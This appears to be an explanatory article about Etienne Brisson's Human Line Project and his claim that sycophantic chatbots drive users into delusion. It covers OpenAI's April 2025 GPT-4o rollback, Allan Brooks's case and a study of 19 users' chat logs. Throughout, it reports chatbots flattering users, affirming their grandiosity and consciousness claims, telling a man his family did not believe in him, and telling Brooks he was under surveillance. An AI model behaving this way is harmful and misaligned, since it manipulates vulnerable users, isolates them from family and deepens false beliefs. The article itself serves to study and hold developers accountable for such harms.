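# Etienne Brisson's claim that flattering chatbots drive users into delusion

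## March 2025: the case Brisson started from and what he argues

Etienne Brisson is an entrepreneur from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, who argues that chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can draw ordinary users into delusion over long conversations. In March 2025 he founded the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group for people who have had such episodes and their families. He was 25 and had never worked in technology or psychology. He had dropped out of university and earned a living flipping houses, coaching businesses and managing crews of student painters, according to Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, a profile in the Canadian business publication The Logic. The group sends questionnaires to people who report harm, runs a peer-support server on Discord, and puts members in touch with lawyers, reporters and academics. By November 2025 Brisson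 and a partner, Benjamin Dorey, had put $65,000 of their savings into it. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, dates the founding to the summer of 2025, but Patriquin and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* put it in March, while the relative whose breakdown prompted it was still in hospital.

### Sycophancy, delusion and preference training

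Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thought. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot build on each other's statements over a long exchange until the user firmly holds a false belief. Members of Brisson's group call this a "spiral." The press often writes "AI psychosis," which is not a diagnosis. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), uses "AI-associated psychosis" for delusional beliefs that emerge alongside chatbot use, and adds that scientists do not know why or how the two go together. Heavy use could bring on a delusion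 or result from one that is already developing.

Sycophancy comes partly from preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model to give more of the answers that people rate highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring model to those choices, usually assuming that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally sound one that contradicts him 60 percent of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and training pushes the chatbot toward agreement wherever the choice arises, even if nobody asks for flattery. The score doesn't distinguish an answer that people like because it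 is right from one they like because it is pleasant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same fault, in which the model exploits quirks in its human evaluators and its answers look better without being better.

Another explanation is commercial. In Université Laval's *Quand l'IA joue au psychologue* (2026), a professor named Marois argues that companies whose business model encourages heavier use will build tools that flatter users and avoid contradicting them. This is compatible with the first explanation but places the blame differently, because it treats flattery as close to a business decision rather than a by-product. Either way, the problem would extend beyond one company, and experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing it would require substantial changes in how developers build and train their models.

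### The relative's case

Brisson told the story behind the group to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons on January 26, 2026. His opening statement is in *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* on openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary transcripts. The official record, the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2026), marks most of his answers to members as translations from French, so a translator chose the English wording of several of his claims.

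In March 2025, Brisson said, a relative with no history of mental illness began using ChatGPT to write a book. The exchanges grew more personal, and the chatbot told him that it was becoming conscious. Within six days he believed this completely. He wanted Brisson, an entrepreneur, to help market the discovery and asked him to test it. Brisson asked the chatbot about humanity, love and consciousness, hoping to break the illusion. By his account, each answer strengthened the relative's belief that the system felt emotions and had passed the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its written conversation from a human's. The relative then began to cut off his family. The chatbot had told him that they did not believe in him and that only ChatGPT did. Six days later he was in a psychiatric ward, where he spent three weeks, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended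 their lives* (2026).

Taken literally, that leaves less than two weeks between ordinary use and the hospital. Patriquin writes of "weeks of interactions," so the exact pace is uncertain, though the order of events is much the same. Brisson also has transcripts of the chats, which he offered to the committee. He said that another witness, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, had read some of them. Patriquin saw screenshots and describes the chatbot's tone as unfailingly reverential. But chat logs cannot show whether the relative would have fallen ill that spring without a chatbot.

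Brisson told the committee that he at first thought this was an isolated case. He then wrote to people who had posted about similar episodes on Reddit, and six of the first ten replies reported a hospitalization or a death. This is weak evidence about users in general, because he had sought out people in trouble. Patriquin judged that even after months of collecting such stories, Brisson's view of chatbots came almost entirely from what had happened to the relative.

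### What Brisson argues

Brisson's claim about flattery is his shortest. When a committee member asked how a country might control the use of AI, he complained that ChatGPT's users aren't told it is "trained to say what we want to hear." He did not explain how such training works. Preference training does have that result, but it isn't quite the aim. Developers train chatbots to get high ratings, and agreement comes as a side effect. According to openparliament.ca, Adler described it as an accident in which OpenAI wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to and ended up with one that amplified whatever they said. Brisson called what he read in the relative's conversations "manipulation," which suggests a purpose, but he did not tell the committee whose purpose it was.

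Brisson had made a second claim, about isolation, to The Logic in November 2025. In Patriquin's paraphrase, he said that in cases like the relative's, chatbots convince users of their own genius or righteousness and so cut them off from the people close to them. Patriquin quotes him directly as saying, "They're very similar to cults that way." Late in 2025, Brisson spoke to Harrison Dupré about how hard it is for people to admit that they have fallen for something, and compared the situation to "an abusive relationship."

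The cult comparison combines two behaviors. Praising a user's genius is plain sycophancy. Telling a man that his family does not believe in him goes further than agreement, unless the chatbot was echoing his own complaints, which only the full transcript could show. People who have been through spirals describe both patterns. Adam Thomas, a group member from Oregon, told Longmore (2025), in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, that ChatGPT never gave him commands and only validated sensations he already had. Micky Small, a former crisis counselor in California, told the same reporter that it had directed her to meet a supposed long-lost partner, who never appeared. Her story is much closer to a cult than his. A cult also has a leader who profits from the followers' devotion. The closest equivalent here is a company that profits from longer use, an argument that Marois makes but Brisson did not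 make in the interview.

Brisson told the committee that people rely on a chatbot "as we would a doctor" even though it hallucinates, meaning that it states invented facts as true. He put the rate at 28.4 percent and gave no source. No single figure could be right, since the rate depends on the model and the questions. Users do get some warning. A photograph in The Hustle shows a ChatGPT screen with a reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the reminder gives no rate and does not mention flattery. AMI-Québec, a mental health organization that lists Brisson's project among its references, describes a similar danger as "deification," the belief that a chatbot contains all the world's knowledge and is always reliable. It passes on a suggestion that chatbots should carry warning labels.

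In this part of his testimony, Brisson said the damage "comes from the fact that it hallucinates to such an enormous degree," which complicates the usual summary of his position. Hallucination and sycophancy are different faults, and a developer who fixed one would not necessarily fix the other. A chatbot can invent a court ruling that the user would rather not hear about, or praise a bad poem without inventing any facts. Brisson does not say so, but the two faults plausibly work together in a delusional spiral, where a chatbot's tendency to flatter makes it more likely to invent what the user hopes to hear, such as a claim to be conscious.

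Brisson's broadest claim is that the danger goes beyond children and vulnerable people. "This can happen to anyone," he told the committee. The Hustle attributed the same view to him in 2025, saying that if it could happen to the relative, it could happen to anyone. One such case supports the modest claim that a clean psychiatric history does not guarantee safety. It does not show that everyone runs the same risk. Researchers disputed that idea in 2026, and Brisson does not seem to believe it either. He told The Logic that "lonely people are prone to mental health problems" and that people who cannot get therapy turn to a chatbot as the easiest solution.

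Brisson distrusts the companies more for their speed than for their chatbots' flattery. In January 2026 he told the committee that AI developers were in a race, "moving fast and breaking things," and that they were breaking people's mental state. OpenAI's conduct gives some support to both Brisson and the companies. In April 2025 it withdrew, within days, a flattering update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. In October 2025 it said that work with mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by up to 80 percent. Both corrections came after ChatGPT had reached hundreds of millions of people. Adler's testimony is more damaging than Brisson's on this point. He told the committee that OpenAI had publicly called it a priority that ChatGPT should not just reinforce what users said, and then did not test for it, although he had run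 such tests himself for less than a dollar.

### What he wants done

Brisson wants models studied before launch. He told the committee that drugs are tested on rats before humans, whereas ChatGPT's model was tested "on 800 million users." He added that a model could come off the market now that its effects were known, and he asked companies to disclose their systems' limits and what they do not yet understand about them. He did not specify a test, a threshold or a regulator. The choice of test matters because a quick check of single answers would catch a chatbot that praises an obviously bad idea but could easily miss one that persuades a user over six days.

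He also asks for user education, and said at the hearing that the harm "stems greatly from a lack of education" about what AI is and where its boundaries are. Abdelhaq Sari, the member who asked the question, had just proposed education as the thing a government can control, which may have shaped the answer. The answer is somewhat at odds with what Brisson told The Hustle, where he compared chatbots to cigarettes and cars and complained that big companies blame victims. Better instructions would help a lot if most of the harm comes from users' ignorance, but if it comes from how chatbots are trained, well-informed users would still be flattered.

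Brisson told the committee that existing research rested on hypotheses or lacked real data, and that his group, the Human Line Project, now had data and needed funding. The group was already working with Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton and Jared Moore at Stanford.

Brisson told Longmore in December 2025 that "litigation is probably the only way to get change," because he did not think the companies would regulate themselves otherwise. In January he cited the tobacco industry as a precedent to the House of Commons committee, saying it had ignored the reports and responded only when the matter "started hurting their pockets." He expected government rules to come afterward. His first reaction to the relative's breakdown, he told The Hustle, was that this would be "the next mass tort," a kind of litigation in which many people sue over the same product. In March 2025 he contacted Meetali Jain, who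 directs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington, and his group, the Human Line Project, later referred people to her as possible plaintiffs. One of them, Allan Brooks, an Ontario recruiter who is now suing OpenAI, became the group's first employee. The group therefore has an interest in the outcome of the litigation, which is relevant when assessing the cases it publishes.

The link between these harms and GPT-4o comes mainly from chat logs, reporters and the lawsuits. According to Longmore, seven complaints in California allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was prone to sycophancy and manipulation. Brisson mentions neither GPT-4o nor sycophancy in his testimony or in the remarks quoted by The Logic, The National, Futurism, NPR and The Hustle. Another witness at the hearing, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, used the word "sycophantic" while discussing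 children's attachment to chatbots, before Brisson had reached Ottawa. Three days after the hearing, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

Brisson has not said which model the relative was using. It was probably GPT-4o, but it could not have been the version that made sycophancy a news story. The relative was in hospital by the end of March 2025, and OpenAI released that update on April 25, according to Georgetown Law.

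## April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds." Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that it "glazes too much" (slang for "flatters too much") and promised a fix (The Decoder, 2025).

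Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential," according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT answered with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting outright delusions. The cafe question was a joke and the eating disorder was invented, so neither example shows how the model's replies affected anyone.

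OpenAI decided by Sunday, April 27, to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, because this is much quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The same day the company published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback." Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, called that post "relatively thin." On May 2 OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

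### What went wrong in training

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, which includes preference training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

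The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement, and they often rate answers about their own plans and ideas without a better answer to compare them with. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

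OpenAI has not published the weights on its reward signals, but a simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose the total score is (1 − w)P + wU, where P is the primary signal, U is user approval and w is the weight on approval. If a frank answer scores 0.5 higher on P and a flattering one scores 1 higher on U, the flattering answer gets the higher total once w exceeds one third. Training pushes toward frankness at w = 0.3 and toward flattery at w = 0.4, so a small change in weight can reverse its direction. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the balance when combined.

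Memory was one of those changes. OpenAI said that in some cases a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how. One plausible explanation is that when a user's grand theory is stored in memory, the chatbot treats it as settled in later conversations.

### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before any user sees it, looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they would not catch a model that was too flattering to ordinary users.

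The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several versions this way and that the clear winner was one that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test had much the same weakness as the training because it measured approval, which OpenAI had already used in part to train the model.

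The return rate also lends some support to the commercial explanation of flattery. How often users returned had become an important measure inside OpenAI, and the company released the version that brought them back most often. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI set out to flatter people.

Some of the staff who try out each model by hand had doubts. According to OpenAI, they thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the complaint formally. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over its testers' judgment, which it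 later called "the wrong call."

### What OpenAI promised

On April 29 OpenAI promised to steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The choice of personalities helps people who dislike flattery but does little for those who enjoy it.

OpenAI made more substantial promises on May 2. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would publish known limitations with each update. It also conceded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

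OpenAI's release notes show some follow-through. The notes for a June 2025 update to voice mode listed known limitations. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples in which the model acknowledges a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. A new section discouraged language that could isolate users from other people, which closely resembles what Brisson says happened to the relative. However, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI still released HH.

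### How the dates fit Brisson's argument

The episode strongly supports one part of Brisson's argument. OpenAI itself wrote that the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," and it traced the fault partly to training on user approval. OpenAI did not say that anyone had become delusional as a result, and the dates show that the update could not have started the two cases most closely tied to Brisson's group.

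| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 29 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o |
| March | Brisson's relative comes to believe that ChatGPT is conscious and enters hospital |
| March 27 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o again, with a version that staff call GG |
| April 10 | ChatGPT's memory starts to draw on all past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers |
| April 25 | HH reaches all users |
| April 28–29 | OpenAI withdraws HH and restores GG |
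| May | Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter, goes through his spiral |

HH was fully live for about four days. By Brisson's account, the relative's decline took roughly twelve days, so a decline at that pace could not have happened entirely under HH, although HH could have worsened one already under way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Brooks therefore became delusional after OpenAI withdrew HH, but probably while using a model that Altman considered too flattering.

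If Brisson's timeline is right, GG cannot explain the relative's case, because he was convinced by about March 25, before GG came out. If he was using GPT-4o, it would have been the January version. The release notes for that version mention fresher training data and more emoji, but not flattery. This is only weak evidence that the January version didn't flatter users, because in the notes for HH, OpenAI promised only a model that would feel "more intuitive and effective."

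Other signs suggest that the behavior began before April. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI had no count of such conversations, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

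The expansion of ChatGPT's memory also came too late to have convinced the relative. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a post the company updated as the feature changed, ChatGPT began on April 10, 2025 to use insights from all past conversations. Before that, it kept only a set of saved memories. Free users did not get a lighter version until June 3. The expansion may have mattered in later cases.

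The April version is therefore best understood as an extreme example of a fault that milder versions of GPT-4o seem to have shared. That helps Brisson's argument, since it suggests the problem lasted longer than a week. But it also leaves a gap. Either moderate flattery can cause a spiral when a conversation runs long enough, or something besides flattery played a large part, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

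### Steven Adler and the missing test

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who testified beside Brisson, had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. Within days of the May 2 post, writing as sjadler (2025), he argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know its model was disobeying the company's own goals. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the restored version was any better.

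He was harsher when he testified in January 2026. He took the failure to run such a cheap test as evidence that AI companies in general overlook safety, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). He blamed much of this on competition, because a company that tests thoroughly risks falling behind. He said that anyone could have spotted ChatGPT's misbehavior, but that later failures would be harder to see.

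OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific deployment evaluations for sycophancy, and that its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test, and that Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022. OpenAI calls the lack of a test a blind spot, but Adler considers it neglect. Adler's description fits the record better, because OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk "for a while." However, he had left the company at the end of 2024 and did not see the April decision from inside. A test would have helped only if OpenAI had let a bad score stop the launch, and it had already overridden its own testers.

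Adler (2025) later approached his question about the restored version in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He obtained Brooks's transcripts from May, which run to more than a million words, and ran them through classifiers, automatic tools that label each message. OpenAI had developed these classifiers for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public. Futurism reported that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. The figures come from one conversation, which Adler studied because it had gone badly, so they don't indicate what most users saw. They do show that the model could still agree very persistently after the rollback.

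### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Protests followed, and within days of the launch Altman said paying customers could keep GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

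In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. During a live podcast with Altman shortly before the retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming into the chat. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept."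 Business and education customers kept the model in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI, and outside developers could still use it through the company's programming interface.

The Keep4o campaign was still running in October 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to shut off the oldest version of GPT-4o available to developers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes a supporter who insisted that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Attachment to a chatbot is not a delusion, and many of these users may just have liked how GPT-4o wrote. One campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it run, so people could keep using it without the company.

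## May 2025 to March 2026: the collected cases and their chat logs

To find cases, Brisson sent two questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted publicly about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit, according to Patriquin. The questions cover job loss, hospitalization, whether the person believes the chatbot is conscious, and how their behavior has changed since they began talking to it. Friends and relatives can answer on someone's behalf. By November 2025 the Human Line Project had about 15 employees and volunteers, who searched Reddit and other forums for more people to ask. Other people contacted the group after reading about it in the news.

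### What the counts mean

The group had documented more than 240 cases by late November 2025. On January 26, 2026, Brisson told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that it had "300 cases of psychosis, with 82 hospitalizations and a dozen deaths." Later in the same statement he spoke of "dozens of deaths," which may be a slip or a mistranslation from French. By mid-2026 he had heard from more than 400 people, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Hearing from someone is a looser standard than documenting a case, so this figure may not be comparable to the earlier counts.

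"Psychosis" is probably too strong a word to apply to all 300 cases, because a questionnaire can record a hospital stay but cannot establish a diagnosis. The 82 hospitalizations are more informative because medical records could confirm them, but Brisson did not tell the committee whether anyone had checked those records. Hospitalizations make up about 27 percent of the cases, whereas six of Brisson's first ten replies reported a hospitalization or a death. The drop shows how much such percentages depend on whom the group happens to reach.

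To estimate the risk to an ordinary user, a researcher would also need to know how many similar people used chatbots as heavily without harm. The reports may include duplicates, because two relatives could report the same episode. But they show that the case in Brisson's family was not unique, and the group has used them to find people willing to share their transcripts.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

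Brisson also gave the committee two weekly figures that he attributed to OpenAI. He said that psychotic ideas come up in the ChatGPT conversations of 540,000 users, and suicidal thoughts in those of 2.5 million. His source is evidently OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users who show possible signs of three kinds of distress.

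| Possible sign in a given week | OpenAI's estimate | Share of 800 million users | Brisson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 540,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | none |

Brisson's first figure is roughly right, but his second is about twice what OpenAI's estimate implies. He may have added the last two rows, which come to 2.4 million. That would be a mistake, because emotional attachment is not suicidal thinking and OpenAI warns that some users appear in more than one group.

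Even the correct figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any population of 800 million includes many people with psychosis or mania, whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI also says that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases caught. Suppose that 0.02 percent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.07 percent of users, and nearly three quarters of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how close this example is to the truth.

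The estimate could also be too low for Brisson's purposes. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal. It might not count a calm, coherent user who firmly believes he has overturned physics.

News reports have also applied the estimate too broadly. *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, in Windows Central, described the 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, which is a different group from the one the estimate covers. The Hustle applied the weekly rate to a billion monthly users and got nearly 700,000.

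### Allan Brooks

Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who became the group's first employee, is its best-known case. He was 48 when he spoke to CBS News. For a couple of years he had asked ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 his son wanted a simple explanation of pi, so Brooks asked the chatbot. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

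Brooks was skeptical and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school. ChatGPT replied that this was probably an advantage because it gave him a "unique perspective," he told Michigan Public. Eight hours into the discussion, he asked whether he was crazy. According to The Hustle, the chatbot answered that he sounded like someone whose questions "stretch the edges of human understanding."

Other members of the group had similar exchanges. Micky Small, the Californian whom ChatGPT sent to meet a nonexistent partner, often asked whether the woman was real. The chatbot insisted that she was "not theoretical." Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man with a background in coding, spent six months trying to build a therapy chatbot after ChatGPT told him that he had discovered a new way to train AI. When his tests failed, he asked whether the project was real, and by his account it always said yes. All three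 users gave the chatbot a chance to disagree with the fantasy, but it contradicted their doubts. Flattery combined with invention, two faults that Brisson's testimony treats as one, therefore fits these exchanges better than agreement alone.

ChatGPT told Brooks that his mathematics could break encryption. He came to believe that he had uncovered a message from aliens and that his work had made the chatbot sentient. With the chatbot's encouragement, he contacted the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them. CBS News reports that ChatGPT then told him government agencies had him under surveillance. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons, while ChatGPT told him that other people did not understand. The episode lasted three weeks according to Patriquin and 30 days according to The Hustle.

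The agencies never replied, and he began to feel less certain. He then asked Google's Gemini about the claims, and it eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. A chatbot therefore also helped to end the delusion, possibly because his conversation with Gemini did not build on weeks of shared fantasy. Members of the group also report unsettling conversations with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so this case doesn't show that Gemini is safe in general.

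Brooks told The Hustle that when he challenged ChatGPT, it replied that its top priority was to keep users engaged. This reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's intentions. A model's output is not a reliable source on its maker's motives, and a chatbot that tends to agree with people may well agree with an angry accusation.

Brooks told Michigan Public that he had suicidal thoughts afterward and had no earlier mental health problems. He is now in therapy. He met Brisson through one of the Reddit questionnaires and joined the staff in the fall of 2025. He oversees the group's moderators, sorts through new members' cases and helps run its support meetings.

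Brooks's story also reached people who were still in spirals. A New York man who goes by James had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT, which he believed was sentient, from OpenAI. He recognized himself a few paragraphs into a New York Times article about Brooks. Nicholls had a similar reaction to a television report. The publicity clearly helped them, but it also means later accounts are not entirely independent of Brooks's, because some people learned how to describe their own experiences by hearing about his.

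### The lawsuits of November 2025

The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed the seven California lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT caused delusions, mental health crises and suicides. Brooks alleges in his suit that his conversations with ChatGPT ruined his reputation, alienated him from his family and sent him into a mental health crisis. OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation." Brooks was still waiting for news of his suit in mid-2026.

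A month later, in December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs," according to Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, is the most detailed study so far of transcripts from such cases. Neither the letter nor the lawsuits establish that flattery caused the harm, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

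### Three kinds of delusion

Brooks told The Hustle that he sees three kinds of delusion in the group. Scientific delusions, like his own, concern mathematics and logic. Spiritual ones are harder to disprove. In the persecutory kind, the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict.

Small's case is largely spiritual. She already believed in past lives, and ChatGPT told her that she had lived thousands of them, including one as an Egyptian priestess. It also promised that her soulmate would appear at a particular time and place, which, unlike the past lives, she could check. Small went to a beach in April 2025, but nobody came. Her spiral ended about a month later, when nobody came to a bookstore either. Her spiral and Brooks's both ended when part of the story was tested outside the conversation, although hers continued after the first failed test.

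Brooks's categories are a useful rough guide for moderators, but they overlap. His own delusion was scientific, yet it included a belief in government surveillance. His persecutory category is broader than the psychiatric one, which involves a false belief that others are trying to harm the person. For example, a chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel with his sister may be sycophantic even if no one is deluded. His list also has no obvious place for the belief that ChatGPT is conscious, which James and Brisson's relative both came to hold.

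### The study of 19 users' chat logs

Brisson told the committee in January 2026 that "no one has read the conversations" or understood how manipulative they were. By then, Jared Moore's team at Stanford and other universities was already collecting conversations for a study that appeared in March. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their logs. Brisson's group, the Human Line Project, supplied other logs with users' consent and identifying details removed.

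The final sample had 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. The median conversation had about 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations contain much of the material. The team dropped eight logs that were not in English and some that it could not easily process. It also dropped any that showed no sign of delusion, so it could not measure how often people have long, flattering conversations and remain well.

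The study also isn't independent of Brisson's cases. Moore and colleagues thank him, Brooks and the Human Line Project for connecting them with participants, and some of the 19 had already told their stories to the press, so the 19 shouldn't be added to the group's count as new cases. But the study provides better evidence than the questionnaires because a transcript records what the chatbot wrote at the time. Reporters had also confirmed the real-world events in some of the logs. OpenAI contributed a gift and computing credits to the research, and Google also gave credits, so both companies with an interest in the subject and their critics supported the work.

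#### How the team labeled the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. Six cover sycophancy, and others cover delusional content, romantic or platonic attachment, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health. There were almost 400,000 messages, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of at least seven counted as a match for most codes, but the most sensitive ones required at least a nine.

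To check the results, the researchers labeled 560 messages themselves, and their majority verdicts matched the model's 77.9 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance, was 0.566. Together, these numbers imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 49 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than with the model, at 0.613 on a similar measure for several raters.

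That is good enough for broad patterns but weak for some individual codes. Agreement between the model and the humans was only 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities. Two researchers also read all 133 messages the model had flagged for violent thoughts and upheld 82.

#### How much the chatbots flattered

Moore and colleagues write in their introduction that sycophancy appears in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages, but a chart caption gives the figure as more than 70 percent. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the lower figure in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The chart averages the rate across participants, so the higher figure may come from pooling all the messages, which would give more weight to the heaviest users. Moore and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the lower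 figure is safer to quote.

Both numbers probably overstate flattery in the ordinary sense. One of the six sycophancy codes applies when a chatbot restates what the user has said to show that it understands, which a good listener also does. That code alone covered 36.3 percent of chatbot messages. A more telling figure is the 37.5 percent of messages in which chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that his insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP."

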